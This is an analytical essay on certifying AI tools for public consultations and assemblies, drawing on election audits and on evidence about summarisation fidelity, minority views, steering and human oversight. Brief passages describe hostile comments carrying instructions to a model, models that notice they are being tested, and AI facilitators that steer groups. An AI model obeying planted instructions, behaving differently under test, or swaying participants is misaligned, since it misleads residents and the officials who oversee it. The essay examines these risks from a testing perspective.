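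Appel and Stark calculate that if a hacked machine alters 5% of the votes in a contest and 7% of the affected voters notice, 4.65% of the votes remain altered, enough to change a fairly close result. About one voter in 285 would complain. Officials could not rerun an election on that evidence, because a voter can't prove that the printout differs from what they chose on the screen.

Rivest and Wack counted such machines as software-independent, since a voter could in principle detect the change. Appel and Stark think the definition is too weak because it ignores who detects an error and what they can do about it. They prefer two stricter tests. A system is contestable if, whenever a software fault changes the result, it can produce public evidence that the result is untrustworthy. It is defensible if, whenever the result is right, officials can produce convincing evidence that it is right,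 despite any faults. Hand-marked ballots can pass both tests if officials store them securely.

#### Checking the result instead of the machine

Risk-limiting audits can produce this evidence. After the machines report a winner, auditors examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they don't find it, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the machines' result. With a 5% risk limit, the audit has at least a 95% chance of correcting a wrong result.

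In a simple version for two candidates, the auditors start with a score of 1. Suppose the machines gave the winner 60% of the vote. The auditors multiply the score by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, for each sampled ballot for the winner, and by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, for each one for the loser. They confirm the result if the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit of 5%.

If the election was really a tie, the average multiplier is 1 (half of 1.2 plus half of 0.8). The score then does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. If the winner really got 60%, the auditors need about 150 ballots on average. At 52%, they need about 3,700. The sample size depends on how close the result was, and hardly at all on how many people voted.

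An audit of incomplete or altered ballots could confirm the wrong winner, so officials also need compliance audits, which check that they followed the procedures for keeping the ballots safe. In *Evidence-Based Elections*, Stark and Wagner (2012) combined software-independent machines, compliance audits and risk-limiting audits into an alternative to the existing rules for certifying equipment. In their view, an election should produce "convincing evidence that it found the real winners" (quoted in Election Academy, 2012), or officials should report that it cannot.

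Stark and Wagner also objected that certification is expensive, which keeps out new manufacturers and can give existing ones too much influence over the regulator. *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (2018) summarises their proposal to require audits and let officials choose machines that make audits easy. The same incentive could work for consultations. A council that had to publish the results of a blind check for every consultation would soon prefer software that links each claim in a report to the comments behind it.

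Audits can't replace certification entirely, because they show whether the right candidate won but not whether a machine protects voters' privacy or whether a blind voter can use it. Laboratories can test both before election day.

### What would play the part of the paper ballot

A certificate for a city's consultation tool would not show that its bus report is right. To show that, the city would need a record that was made before the AI did anything, that people can read without the AI's help, and that nobody has altered.

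The original written comments already provide such a record. The city would have to keep all of them, including those that the software discarded as coming from bots, since screening can change a result more than any later step. On the closing date it could publish the number of comments and a digital fingerprint of the archive, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a single comment. For voice messages and letters in other languages, the record has to be the recording or the original letter, because an unchecked AI transcript or translation, like a ballot printed by a touchscreen machine, may contain the machine's errors.

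The recount is the hardest part to copy. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate election, only one vote in 10,000 was too ambiguous for officials to interpret, and scanners agreed with the hand count 99.99% of the time. In the British benefits consultation, pairs of reviewers gave identical answers for only 65% of responses. A full rereading of the city's comments would therefore produce another interpretation rather than a true count.

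An election audit also tests one claim, that a particular candidate won, whereas a consultation report makes dozens. The city could still audit narrower claims, such as that the report covers every topic raised by at least 2% of the comments. Analysts who have not seen the report would read a random sample, and if three or more comments raised the same unlisted topic, the city would search the whole archive for it and correct the report. A sample of about 315 comments has a 95% chance of including at least three of the 200 about the hospital. At 54 seconds per comment, reading the sample would take less than five hours. The method assumes that the analysts recognise the three comments as being about the same topic, which is more likely if they read them close together.

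Residents could also do some of the checking. Weinberg wants organisers to return AI-written syntheses to participants, so that they can correct them before decision-makers see them. If residents are as inattentive as the voters in the experiment, only 14 of the 200 people who wrote about the hospital would notice that the synthesis left it out. Unlike the voters, though, residents could use their original comments to prove what they wrote. Fourteen such complaints about one neighbourhood would be good evidence of a fault, though the check works only if the city has promised to act on them.

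An AI's work in an assembly is harder to check than a vote count. Members' votes on each recommendation are a kind of ballot, though a poor one if they haven't read the text. A recording of the discussion lets people check the AI's summary of it, but no record can show what members would have said without an AI facilitator. In Google DeepMind's charity experiment, the facilitator seems to have influenced people by repeating their own proposals, so even an accurate transcript would record only the distorted discussion. Facilitation therefore can't be software-independent as counting can, and organisers could detect a slant only by comparing groups that had the AI with groups that didn't.

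### Proposals for certifying AI

No certificate for AI in public deliberation exists yet. Weinberg reported in May 2026 that these tools had no established international standard or certification framework, and called the field a "near-total standards vacuum". A vendor that calls its consultation software certified probably has a different kind of certificate, such as one for information security or for how the company manages AI. Neither shows that the tool represents comments accurately.

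Weinberg proposes internationally recognised certification, modelled on election technology. Bodies such as the OECD and ISO would set minimum requirements for transparency, auditability, the protection of minority voices and control over participants' data. Public bodies could use only tools that met these requirements, so the certificate would in effect be a licence. The voting precedent suggests that certification would also need checks on individual results. Weinberg asks for some of these, including the participant reviews and a way for people to seek correction if a report misrepresents them. But Weinberg finds that public bodies routinely give up their right to audit vendors' systems, or use it badly. A council that did so would have a certificate but no means of checking the result.

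The Forum on Information and Democracy, which implements a partnership that 54 states have endorsed, proposes a voluntary label modelled on Fairtrade. The provider would first assess itself, mainly to learn what it needs to improve, and an accredited independent body would then decide whether to award the label. Audits and public complaints could lead to warnings and eventually to withdrawal of the label.

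The Forum argues for a label because buyers can't judge the quality of AI systems. Buyers in that position tend to choose on price, and good products lose out to cheap ones. A council comparing consultation tools has the same problem. But the Forum's criteria include the provider's governance, working conditions and environmental record as well as its system's fairness and privacy. A well-run company could meet many of them with a tool that drops minority views.

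Voluntary labels also tend to have limited reach. The Forum notes that Fairtrade products are still niche and that only 5% of the world's forests are certified. To avoid capture by industry, it recommends that non-governmental organisations lead the standard-setting, with AI developers among the participants, and suggests that companies might have a symbolic role in governing the scheme. But companies that have little say can ignore the label or set up a less demanding one.

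A third proposal addresses how much human involvement a system needs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, based on whether the user acts as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An outside body would issue an "autonomy certificate" specifying the highest level at which an agent may work, given its technical design and the setting. The city's tool might be allowed to sort comments with an analyst only observing, but need an analyst's approval for the list of themes.

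This certificate comes closest to what a council wants to know, since it would connect test results to the amount of checking. But it describes a person's role, not how well they perform it. An approver who spends 19 seconds on each comment and accepts nearly everything would satisfy the certificate while adding little protection.

California's Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the attorney general designate independent private organisations to certify AI systems. Developers of certified systems would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Such protection would give companies a strong reason to seek a certificate, and also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

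It would matter much less for consultation tools, because losing a comment isn't a legal injury and residents rarely sue over it. Vendors would need another reason to pay for testing. Public buyers could provide one by accepting only certified tools, which the Forum also suggests as a way to spread its label. A single town would have little influence, but a national government that runs hundreds of consultations a year could probably create a market for certified tools by itself.

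## What a certificate for deliberative AI would have to establish

A certificate for a consultation or assembly tool would have to cover at least eight properties. Nobody has set pass marks for them, so the marks below are examples chosen with the city's bus consultation in mind.

| Property | What it means | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The output matches what participants said and how many said it | No unsupported claims in a sample of 300; themes match blind analysts' about as well as the analysts match each other |
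| Preservation of minority views | Positions that few people hold still appear, in a form those people would recognise | The tool loses fewer than 1% of the views that 1% to 5% of participants hold |
| No steering | The tool doesn't move a group towards a conclusion | Groups that use it finish within 2 percentage points of groups that don't |
| Equal performance | The tool works equally well for every language and social group | It meets the other marks separately for each one |
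| Resistance to manipulation | Participants can influence the output only through the views they express | No known type of attack changes a theme or a count |
| Same behaviour in use | The tool does as well in real consultations as in the laboratory | Blind checks of live results match the test results |
| Stability after updates | A new version does as well as the old one | It passes a fresh set of tests before anyone uses it |
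| Traceability and contestability | Participants can see how the tool used their words and get mistakes corrected | Nine in ten residents in a trial can find their comment and challenge its label |

### Fidelity

A summary can misstate what somebody said or leave it out, and a single score may not reveal either error. Common scoring methods measure how much a summary's content overlaps with the source. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) point out in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* that a summary can still score well when it turns a speaker's opposition into support. Their method compares everything a summary attributes to a speaker with what that person said, so omissions and distortions show up separately for each speaker.

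When researchers tested five language models' summaries of European Parliament debates, the models did worse on speeches from the middle of a debate, on speakers who didn't use English, and on parties that were not left of centre. Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention made no difference. Summarising each speech separately and then combining the results reduced the neglect of the middle speeches, but gaps between languages and parties remained. A certifier would therefore have to test a tool's whole process, because the same model can do better or worse depending on how the software feeds it the text.

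The results also depend on the kind of text. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that the order of short written opinions had no meaningful effect when models summarised them. A certificate based on short comments would be weak evidence of how a system handles assembly transcripts, and vice versa.

Testing whether an AI has invented claims is fairly easy, but testing whether it has identified the right themes is much harder. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon et al., 2026) tested four models on 1,260 public comments about a US proposal on which foods shops must stock if they accept federal food benefits. The models were 93% to 96% accurate at identifying whether a comment supported the proposal. But when they named each comment's main theme in their own words, all four agreed on only 1.4% of comments, even after the researchers had grouped labels with similar meanings.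 When they chose from 17 categories written by experts, all four agreed on 30%, and their accuracy on themes ranged from 41% to 70%.

If a certificate covered only how well these four models separate support from opposition, they would look interchangeable, even though a minister reading their reports would get four different accounts of why people objected.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

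If people disagree with each other about the themes, 70% accuracy could be poor or about as good as anyone could achieve. The certifier then needs a human baseline and has to decide how far below it the tool may fall.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) sets out how to build a fair one in medicine. Several clinicians apply the same criteria to the same cases without seeing the AI's scores or one another's, and the organisers decide beforehand how to resolve disagreements. The article also separates disagreements that reveal a mistake from those that are defensible. Clinicians should settle whether a medical note kept an instruction to seek emergency care, because that question has a right answer. Whether the note is complete enough is a matter of judgement, and the range of opinions is worth keeping. Similarly, analysts can settle whether a report mentions the hospital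 bus, but they may reasonably differ over whether "access to services" is an adequate heading for it.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) sets out a formal test for comparing an AI with human annotators. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The testers leave out one person at a time and check whether the AI agrees with the others about as well as that person did, with some allowance for the AI being cheaper. The AI passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people. This is a weakness for deliberation, because the AI can pass even if it does worse than the one analyst who knows the neighbourhood.

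The same research group's later version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), doesn't need everyone to label every item. It takes three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the AI's, and measures how much agreement falls. It scores agreement on a scale that, like Cohen's kappa, allows for chance, and by default it lets disagreement rise by a tenth. If people agree at 0.7, agreement with the AI on the panel may fall to 0.67, but if people agree at only 0.3, it may fall to 0.23. The AI therefore gets more leeway on tasks that people find ambiguous. When human agreement is close to zero, even random answers can pass, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2.

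They ran it with 18 models on 20 sets of material. Models passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and in 47% with each model's best prompt. About 100 items were often enough to reach a verdict. But a random sample of 100 comments from the bus consultation would contain about two on the hospital, and a tool could misfile both with little effect on the result.

Omar and colleagues found a related problem in simulations with a larger and a smaller group of people who saw the items differently. An AI that copied the larger group usually passed, while one that copied the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. They propose running the test separately within each group, which requires at least three people from that group to label every item. For the bus consultation, the city would have to recruit both analysts and residents of the neighbourhood that is losing its bus.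 They also offer a stricter version of the test that fails an AI for making people look more unanimous than they are.

Experts can also disagree for principled reasons. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses, and on four factors they disagreed more than chance would predict. They disagreed most on the highest-stakes items, which the researchers attribute to different views about what an AI should do. Averaging these ratings would produce a standard that none of the experts held. A certifier who found a similar split among consultation analysts should publish it and choose a standard openly.

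### How many tests it takes to protect minority views

A human baseline shows whether a tool is about as good as people on typical comments. To protect minority views, the certifier also has to show that the tool rarely loses one, and small tests can't do that. If a tool loses a share p of minority views, its chance of getting through n independent tests without losing any is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting the chance of no failures in n independent trials to 5% and solving for the failure rate p gives about 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a perfect record. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon whose last 50 operations had no complications can rule out, with 95% confidence, only complication rates above about 6%.

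So a certifier who wants to show that a tool loses fewer than 1% of minority views needs about 300 tests without a failure. The trouble is that good tools would often fail. A tool that loses only one view in a thousand has a 26% chance of losing at least one in 300. Running more tests and allowing a few failures gives the same assurance and is fairer to good tools:

| Failures allowed | Tests needed to show a loss rate below 1% | Chance that a tool losing 1 in 1,000 passes |
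|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% |

The certifier must also count every attempt. A tool that loses exactly 1% of minority views would pass the 299-test version one time in 20. If the vendor could try ten times with fresh tests and report only the best result, the tool would have about a 40% chance of passing.

The formula works only if the tests are independent. The 200 comments about the hospital count as one test, because a tool without a hospital theme loses all of them together. Losses of views from the same consultation are also correlated, because one bad list of themes can leave out several views. Suppose the certifier takes ten minority views from each of 30 consultations, and losses within a consultation have a correlation of 0.2. The 300 views are then equivalent to only about 107 independent tests, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 2.8%.

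Somebody also has to find those views without the AI. If three analysts each read 1,000 comments from each of the 30 consultations, at 54 seconds per comment, the work would take 1,350 hours. The OECD cites an estimate that the British government could save 75,000 hours a year by using Consult everywhere. The analysts' work would take less than 2% of that time, but it would be far too much for one town.

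An easier test is to hide 20 invented comments that share an unusual concern among 1,000 real ones and check whether the tool's report mentions that concern. The tester knows the right answer in advance and can repeat the test on many archives. But invented comments tend to be neater than real ones, so a tool may find them more easily. Someone other than the vendor should write them and make some as vague and rambling as residents' comments can be.

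Certifiers should test the finished report against the original comments, rather than test each stage separately and add up the results. If transcription, theme-finding, sorting and drafting each had an upper bound of 1% on their error rate, the total of 4% would be too pessimistic, because all four stages are unlikely to be at their worst plausible rate at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about this compounding when people combine bounds from the 3/n rule. Testing the finished report avoids this problem and also catches errors that arise between stages.

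The certifier must also decide what counts as a minority view. People who feel that their opinion is unusual and people whose opinion is unusual are mostly different people, so a test built around one group could miss the other. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* scores a statement by how many factions it represents, instead of classifying individual opinions. Members of each faction rate from 1 to 5 how well the statement reflects their view, and the statement covers the faction if the average is at least 3.75. Every faction counts equally, so with factions of five, four, two and two people, a statement that satisfies only the two largest covers half of the factions, although they contain 69% of the people.

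That measure would suit an assembly, whose members can do the rating. The thesis instead used AI simulations of Swiss lawmakers, whose reliability varied by party. For the Social Democrats, the simulated ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings based on the lawmakers' own speeches, but for the right-wing Swiss People's Party the correlation was only 0.22. A certifier who used simulated raters to save money could protect some parties' minorities much better than others'.

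### Weinberg's criterion

Weinberg would bar any tool that fails to protect dissenting and rare contributions "at rates comparable to unmediated human synthesis". This is a good condition of use because a vendor couldn't make up for lost minority views with a high average score. It also requires the tool only to do about as well as human staff, who aren't expected to be perfect either.

It is difficult to show that a tool is "comparable" to people because a smaller allowed difference requires a larger test. Suppose people and the tool both preserve 90% of minority views. To have an 80% chance of showing that the tool is no more than 5 percentage points worse, testers would need about 450 views each for people and the tool. A margin of 10 points would require about 110 views each, and a margin of 2 points about 2,800.

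With less data, the outcome depends on the burden of proof. If analysts preserve 27 of 30 minority views and the tool preserves 24, the tool could plausibly be anywhere from 28 percentage points worse to 8 points better. A rule that bars only tools shown to be worse would let this one through, and vendors would prefer small tests because they are less likely to reveal a shortfall. A stricter rule would bar the tool until tests showed it was about as good as the analysts. Weinberg wants tools' performance to be demonstrated, which suggests the stricter rule.

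The choice of people to compare a tool with matters as much as the margin. In the transport department's tests, two researchers agreed with each other far more than paid online workers did, so a tool could be comparable to the workers and clearly worse than the researchers. Nobody has measured how many minority views a typical council team loses when it writes a report by hand. If it loses 40%, a tool that also lost 40% would meet the criterion. A fixed minimum, such as the 1% in the table, would prevent that, but human analysts might not meet it.

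An outright ban also relies on people doing the work instead. A council that can't afford analysts might read only a sample of the comments, or none. A tool that loses 10% of minority views could still be an improvement for that council, and a ban could leave the hospital comments unread. Weinberg's rule makes most sense for governments with enough staff to do the job without AI. Other governments should compare the tool with what they would do without it, provided they publish its loss rate.

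### Languages and social groups

Good results in one language can hide bad ones in another. If 270 of 300 flawless tests were in English and 30 in Polish, the upper bound on the failure rate in Polish would be about 10%. Each language therefore needs its own 300 tests, which makes 3,000 for ten languages. A tool that loses one view in a thousand would have a 5% chance of passing all 3,000, so the certifier would have to allow some failures. If the certifier ran 773 tests in each language and allowed up to three failures in each, the tool would have a 92% chance of passing in all ten, but this would take 7,730 tests.

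Performance still differs by language. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) reports that when models summarise a text into several other languages, the results are worse than their English summaries. Adjusting the models' internal processing improved the results, but it helped less for some languages with few resources. A certifier would also struggle most to find 300 real test cases and three qualified readers for these languages.

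It is also hard to test whether a tool performs equally well for different social groups, because many consultations don't ask for people's age, income or disability, and those who answer such questions may differ from those who don't. A certifier could recruit volunteers who agree to share this information, as the transport department did for its blind check. The certificate should then name the groups it covers, because the tests could not support a general statement that the tool "performs equally for all groups".

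### Steering

Steering is probably the most expensive property to test, because the certifier has to give many groups the same question, randomly choose which ones use the tool, and compare the results.

If groups' final support for a proposal has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, a certifier would need about 155 groups with an AI facilitator and 155 without to show that the facilitator shifts average support by less than 5 points in either direction. That sample would give a facilitator with no effect an 80% chance of passing. A 2-point limit would require nearly 1,000 groups of each kind, or more than 15,000 people in groups of eight. Google DeepMind's charity experiment, which found a shift of 5.5 points, had 879 participants.

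Even a large trial on one question isn't enough, because a facilitator could push groups left on immigration and right on taxes. It also matters when the certifier measures opinions. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people who had prepared with a chatbot had shifted further than the video group before the discussion began (0.42 points against 0.24 on a seven-point scale), though not by the end. Li and colleagues note that this early shift could come from careful reflection or from steering. If many groups shift in the same direction, steering becomes more likely, though good arguments can have the same effect.

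A satisfaction survey would be no substitute for such trials, since it would have passed the DeepMind facilitators.

### Attacks, new topics and new versions

To test resistance to manipulation, a certifier can run the tool on an archive of comments, add hostile ones, and run it again. The hostile comments might contain instructions to the model or repeat one demand in hundreds of different wordings. But 300 failed attacks would not show that fewer than 1% of future attacks will succeed. The 3/n rule would support that claim only if future attacks resembled the tested ones, and attackers look for methods the tester didn't try. A certificate could at most record which attacks the tool withstood and when. It also couldn't protect a city from 2,000 machine-written letters about parking, even if the tool sorted them all correctly.

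New topics raise a milder version of the same problem. Omar and colleagues found that whether an AI could replace a person depended mainly on the task. Every model they tried passed on one set of material, and none passed on four others. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that most models scored better on questions with two clear sides than on open-ended ones. A tool that passed on transport and planning might do much worse on assisted dying. The certifier could test a wide range of subjects, leaving the most unusual for last, to get some idea of how fast performance drops as subjects become less familiar.

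Officials can also use a certified tool in untested ways, such as by typing their own instructions. In Najera and colleagues' study, the same model found from 196 to 288 themes in the same comments, depending on how the researchers phrased the request. The certificate would have to specify the exact wording or cover only a few approved versions.

Models may also behave differently because they detect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that newer models more often generated statements that they were in a test. This makes good laboratory results weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere. Testers can make their material look like real work, and a city can check a blind sample of its own results after each consultation.

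Updates are easier to handle, provided that the vendor has to announce them. Once a certifier has built a set of archives with planted views, it can quickly test a new version on them. The certifier must keep the archives secret and replace them regularly, or vendors will tune their tools to pass. Langer and colleagues raise the harder question of whether to repeat tests of human overseers when the staff change as well as when the system does. If a certificate assumes that an analyst approves the themes, the result may not hold after that analyst leaves.

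*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) proposes judging AI systems that deliberate on the quality of the procedure, the reasoning it leads to and the diversity of perspectives. A system that fails on any of these can't claim to deliberate, but passing on all three is only evidence that a system might. The eight properties in the table should work the same way, so that failing one rules a tool out and passing all eight is limited evidence in its favour.

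### Outputs that participants can trace and contest

A certifier can test whether ordinary residents can check and correct a tool's account of their words, as Weinberg recommends. Each resident would submit a comment, receive a report in which the certifier had deliberately mislabelled some comments, and try to find and correct the mistakes. The test would measure how many residents succeed, how long they take, and whether their corrections reach the final report before officials make a decision.

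This property takes the least work to test, and the tests don't require agreement about the right themes. A resident can show that "community impact" doesn't describe what they wrote without proving that "hospital access" is the best label.

The software can send an objection to an inbox, but the council has to employ somebody to read it and allow time to act on it. A certificate could state that the tool makes correction possible, but only a check of the actual consultation could show that corrections happened. Traceability is also much weaker when the AI is a facilitator, because a transcript can't show how the AI changed what members said.

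### Who chooses the tests and defines neutrality

Whoever chooses the past consultations for the test set can determine which systems pass. A ministry might leave out consultations that embarrassed it, and a vendor would prefer questions with two clear sides. The 1% limit on lost views also reflects a judgement about how much analysts' time a small group's concern is worth.

Neutrality is the most political of these choices. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that a system can only approximate it, because a moderate position is still a position and saying nothing tends to favour the stronger side. They describe eight ways to approximate neutrality, each with a drawback. For example, presenting every reasonable view requires deciding which views are reasonable.

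In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a definition of neutrality that a certifier could measure. The neutral answer to a disputed question is the one that both sides approve of equally and as much as possible. They asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues. Answers that gave each side a paragraph came out best most often, and on average the two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5%. The standard answers of every model except xAI's Grok, four of the five tested, got more approval from liberals.

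This test works well for a text that people can read and judge, but poorly for a facilitator, whose influence they may not notice. It also gives opposing sides equal weight whatever their size, which the city might not want. If 200 residents need the hospital bus and 9,800 would gain from the new network, a report that both groups approve of equally would give the small group far more influence than its share of residents. Some people would call that fair to the minority, and others would call it a distortion. The Habermas Machine's revised statements, which gave 36% of the weight to the 29% of people in the minority, would fail a strictly proportional test but might pass one designed to protect minorities.

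Companies and governments already decide what counts as neutral AI. Stray and colleagues describe the AI companies' own neutrality tests as proprietary and opaque, and in July 2025 the White House required government contractors to supply "ideologically neutral" AI. If the government of the day defines neutrality, its opponents have good reason to distrust the certificate.

Weinberg wants international bodies to set the requirements. These bodies have technical experts who can decide how many tests are enough, but they have no special authority to define a fair summary. They could let opposing groups, such as unions and business associations, each write some of the hidden test cases, and they could print the chosen definition of neutrality on the certificate. Critics would still disagree with the definition, but they would know what it was.

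### Which arguments for oversight a certificate could meet

| Argument for keeping people involved | Relevant properties | What a certificate could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI misreports what people said | Fidelity, minority views, equal performance, stability | Meet most of it, for the languages and kinds of topic tested |
| AI steers discussions | No steering, same behaviour in use | Meet part of it, by limiting the average shift |
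| People manipulate the AI | Resistance to manipulation | Meet part of it, for known attacks |
| Citizens must be the authors of the result | Traceability and contestability | Meet part of it, by showing that they can see and change the text |
| Somebody must answer for the result | Fidelity, traceability | Support an official's reliance on routine sorting, but not replace the official |
| Citizens learn by deliberating | None | Nothing |

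The case for human checking is weakest when a tool sorts written comments, because its errors can be measured, the original comments are kept, and a certifier can run thousands of tests without involving residents. A strong certificate could make it unnecessary for an analyst to review every label. A city would still need a smaller check of its own consultation, because a tool that loses 1% of minority views on average might lose an important one there, such as a concern about the local hospital.

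Even an expensive trial of an AI facilitator would show only that it doesn't shift groups' views much on average on the questions tested. An assembly deciding a different question can't know whether, or in which direction, the AI swayed its own discussion. Members who suspected a slant would need the power to switch the AI off, even if it were certified.

Authorship depends on what members do during the deliberation. A certifier can confirm that members are able to open every recommendation, see which comments it came from and rewrite it. But all of those functions could have worked on the bus panel's last afternoon without anyone reading recommendation 23.

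A certificate also doesn't remove the need for someone to answer for the result. It gives a council officer good reason to rely on the tool's counts, but a councillor who tells a resident that the software was certified has not given a reason for cutting the bus service.

Certification is least useful for protecting civic skill, because a tool could pass on all eight properties while doing the grouping, weighing and drafting that panel members would otherwise do themselves. A certifier could add a ninth property, whether people argue better or worse months after using a tool, but testing it would require long-term trials.

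## When oversight could be reduced, and who would decide

A city could learn from a certificate how often a tool loses comments, but someone would still have to decide how much to reduce human checking as a result, and when to restore it. The UK's Department for Transport has already made one such decision about its consultation tool. Regulators in California and Utah have set out stages for withdrawing human supervision from self-driving cars and AI prescribing.

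### The case for checking less

Reviewers can make accurate work worse. Suppose a tool gets a share e of its labels wrong. Reviewers correct a share c of those mistakes, but they also change a share w of the right labels to wrong ones. After the review, the error rate is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

so the review helps only if e is greater than w / (c + w). Reviewers who catch 20% of mistakes and spoil 2% of correct labels will harm any tool that is wrong less than about 9% of the time. If the tool's error rate is 5%, they raise it to 5.9%. The better the tool gets, the stronger this argument becomes.

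But the catch rate can change, and reviewers who catch 60% of mistakes help any tool with an error rate above about 3%. The formula also weights all mistakes equally, although restoring a missing hospital theme is worth more to the city than fixing a hundred debatable labels. The argument against checking every label is therefore much stronger than the argument against checking the list of themes.

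Human checking also limits how many people can take part. Enríquez and colleagues estimate that the cost of running AI models has fallen roughly tenfold a year for work of the same quality. Staff time has not become cheaper, so if a person must watch everything the AI does, that person's pay soon makes up nearly all of the cost. If 10,000 residents deliberate in groups of eight for two hours, one monitor per group would take 2,500 staff hours, while one for every ten groups would take 250. A city that insists on one monitor per group may hold no event.

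This is a good argument against reviewing every output, but many checks are cheap. The Department for Transport estimates that its tool saves 50% to 70% of the cost of a medium-sized consultation, even though staff still spend one to five hours per question reviewing the themes. Enríquez and colleagues, who want AI in deliberation largely because it lowers the cost, still list human validation of AI-generated content among the safeguards.

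A reviewer who can't do the job may also be worse than none, since, as Green argues, the review makes a flawed tool look safe. Utah's AI office has drafted a law against this kind of empty review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a post on a physician's blog, describes the draft, which the office published in November 2026 for medical AI. "Meaningful review" would require a licensed clinician to judge the particular output for the particular patient before it takes effect. Five practices would not count:

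- spot checks that cover only some of the outputs;
- review that happens once the patient has already received the output;
- verifying merely that the software worked or that the paperwork is filled in;
- a default under which the output takes effect if the clinician does nothing;
- review by a clinician who is too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge.

By this standard, the officials who spent a median of 19 seconds on each benefits response may not have reviewed them meaningfully. People may also blame such reviewers heavily. In a malpractice study that Nonalgorithmic cites, about 75% of people sided against a radiologist who had read a scan only after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

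A council could fix this by keeping the reviewer but dropping the false claim that "staff reviewed your responses". An analyst who reads 300 of 10,000 comments and can stop the report is still useful, provided the council tells residents "we checked 300 comments".

### Tasks where people should keep checking

An auditor can't tell from a transcript whether an AI facilitator swayed the participants at a table. A long record without incidents therefore can't justify removing the human overseer from the room, because the record would look the same if the facilitator had been biased all along.

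The weak point of this argument is that the person in the room may not notice either, as participants in Google DeepMind's charity experiment did not seem to. Comparing groups with and without the AI is a better test, but the results come too late to help the affected table, so organisers need both the comparison and a person in the room.

The objection to reducing oversight of final recommendations is that they should be the members' own work. This means members have to check an AI's draft, but it doesn't follow that officials must. An official who rewrites the draft line by line might even make it less the members' own.

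A more practical worry is that a council that stops checking may be unable to start again. The analysts who knew how to read comments will have left, and the budget will have gone elsewhere. The tool may also change. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports a warning about "scope creep" from Michelle Mello of Stanford, who says vendors may be able to change a system significantly after adoption without facing the same scrutiny. Full review doesn't have to continue forever, because a small team that analyses a blind sample in every consultation would preserve the skill and notice changes in the tool.

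### The transport department's optional step

The transport department now requires staff to review its tool's list of themes but lets them choose whether to review how the tool matches those themes to responses. It gives two main reasons. People choose whether to answer a consultation, so the number who raise a theme doesn't measure public opinion. And because human analysts also make mistakes, the department's guidance already tells staff to write "a dominant view was" instead of "47% of respondents felt". If officials use only broad proportions, a moderate number of wrong labels does little harm, but a theme missing from the list won't appear in the report at all.

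This order of priorities is sensible, and the tests support half of it. The tool missed about a quarter of the themes that people found independently, which is a strong reason to keep the theme review.

There is less evidence for making the other check optional. In live use, researchers formally checked the mapping of 720 responses to seven questions, after seeing the tool's answers. Nobody formally scored the mapping on any of the 19 live questions in the department's strategy consultation, even though a blind test on that consultation had found that the tool agreed with a researcher less than two researchers agreed with each other.

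The department also relies on the confidence intervals it gives to staff. The tool produces them by resampling the labelled responses 1,000 times and recording how much each theme's share varies. This accounts for chance in who responded, but it assumes that every label is right. If the tool reported that 20% of 10,000 responses raised a theme, the interval would run from about 19.2% to 20.8%. But if it labelled that theme with the average precision and recall from the blind tests, the share according to human analysts would be about 16%, well outside the interval. This is only an illustration, since accuracy varies between themes and the human labels contain mistakes too.

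Broad proportions are also much more reliable for big themes than for small ones. Suppose the tool wrongly attaches a theme to 1% of the comments that don't mention it. For a theme that 4,000 of 10,000 people raised, this adds 60 false matches, an error of 1.5%. For the hospital theme, it adds 98 to the 200 real ones, so the report would overstate the number of people who raised it by about half. Anyone using the label to find the hospital comments would have to read 298 comments to find 200.

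People who read the labels might also notice an attack on the system. When the department published its evaluation, it was still testing whether malicious responses could influence the tool's analysis.

So the department has good grounds for moving staff from labels to themes, but not for letting a team skip the mapping check completely. A blind check would take about 190 hours if two analysts each labelled 200 responses per question across all 32 live questions, at 54 seconds per response. That is just over 1% of the 15,000 hours that the department says the tool has saved.

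### From a safety driver to an empty seat in California

California lets companies remove the human driver from robotaxis in stages, through a series of permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles. One permit lets a company test cars with a trained safety driver who can take over. Another allows tests with nobody at the wheel, and a third lets the company offer the cars to the public. To charge for rides, a company also needs approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

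Rules that took effect in 2018 required a company that wanted to test without a driver to certify that it had tried the car in controlled conditions like those it would meet on the road. The company also needed a communication link to the car and a plan for police and firefighters who might have to deal with it. Companies had to report crashes within 10 days, and companies testing cars also had to report every year how often someone or something had ended self-driving mode. In 2025 the DMV proposed adding minimum test mileages.

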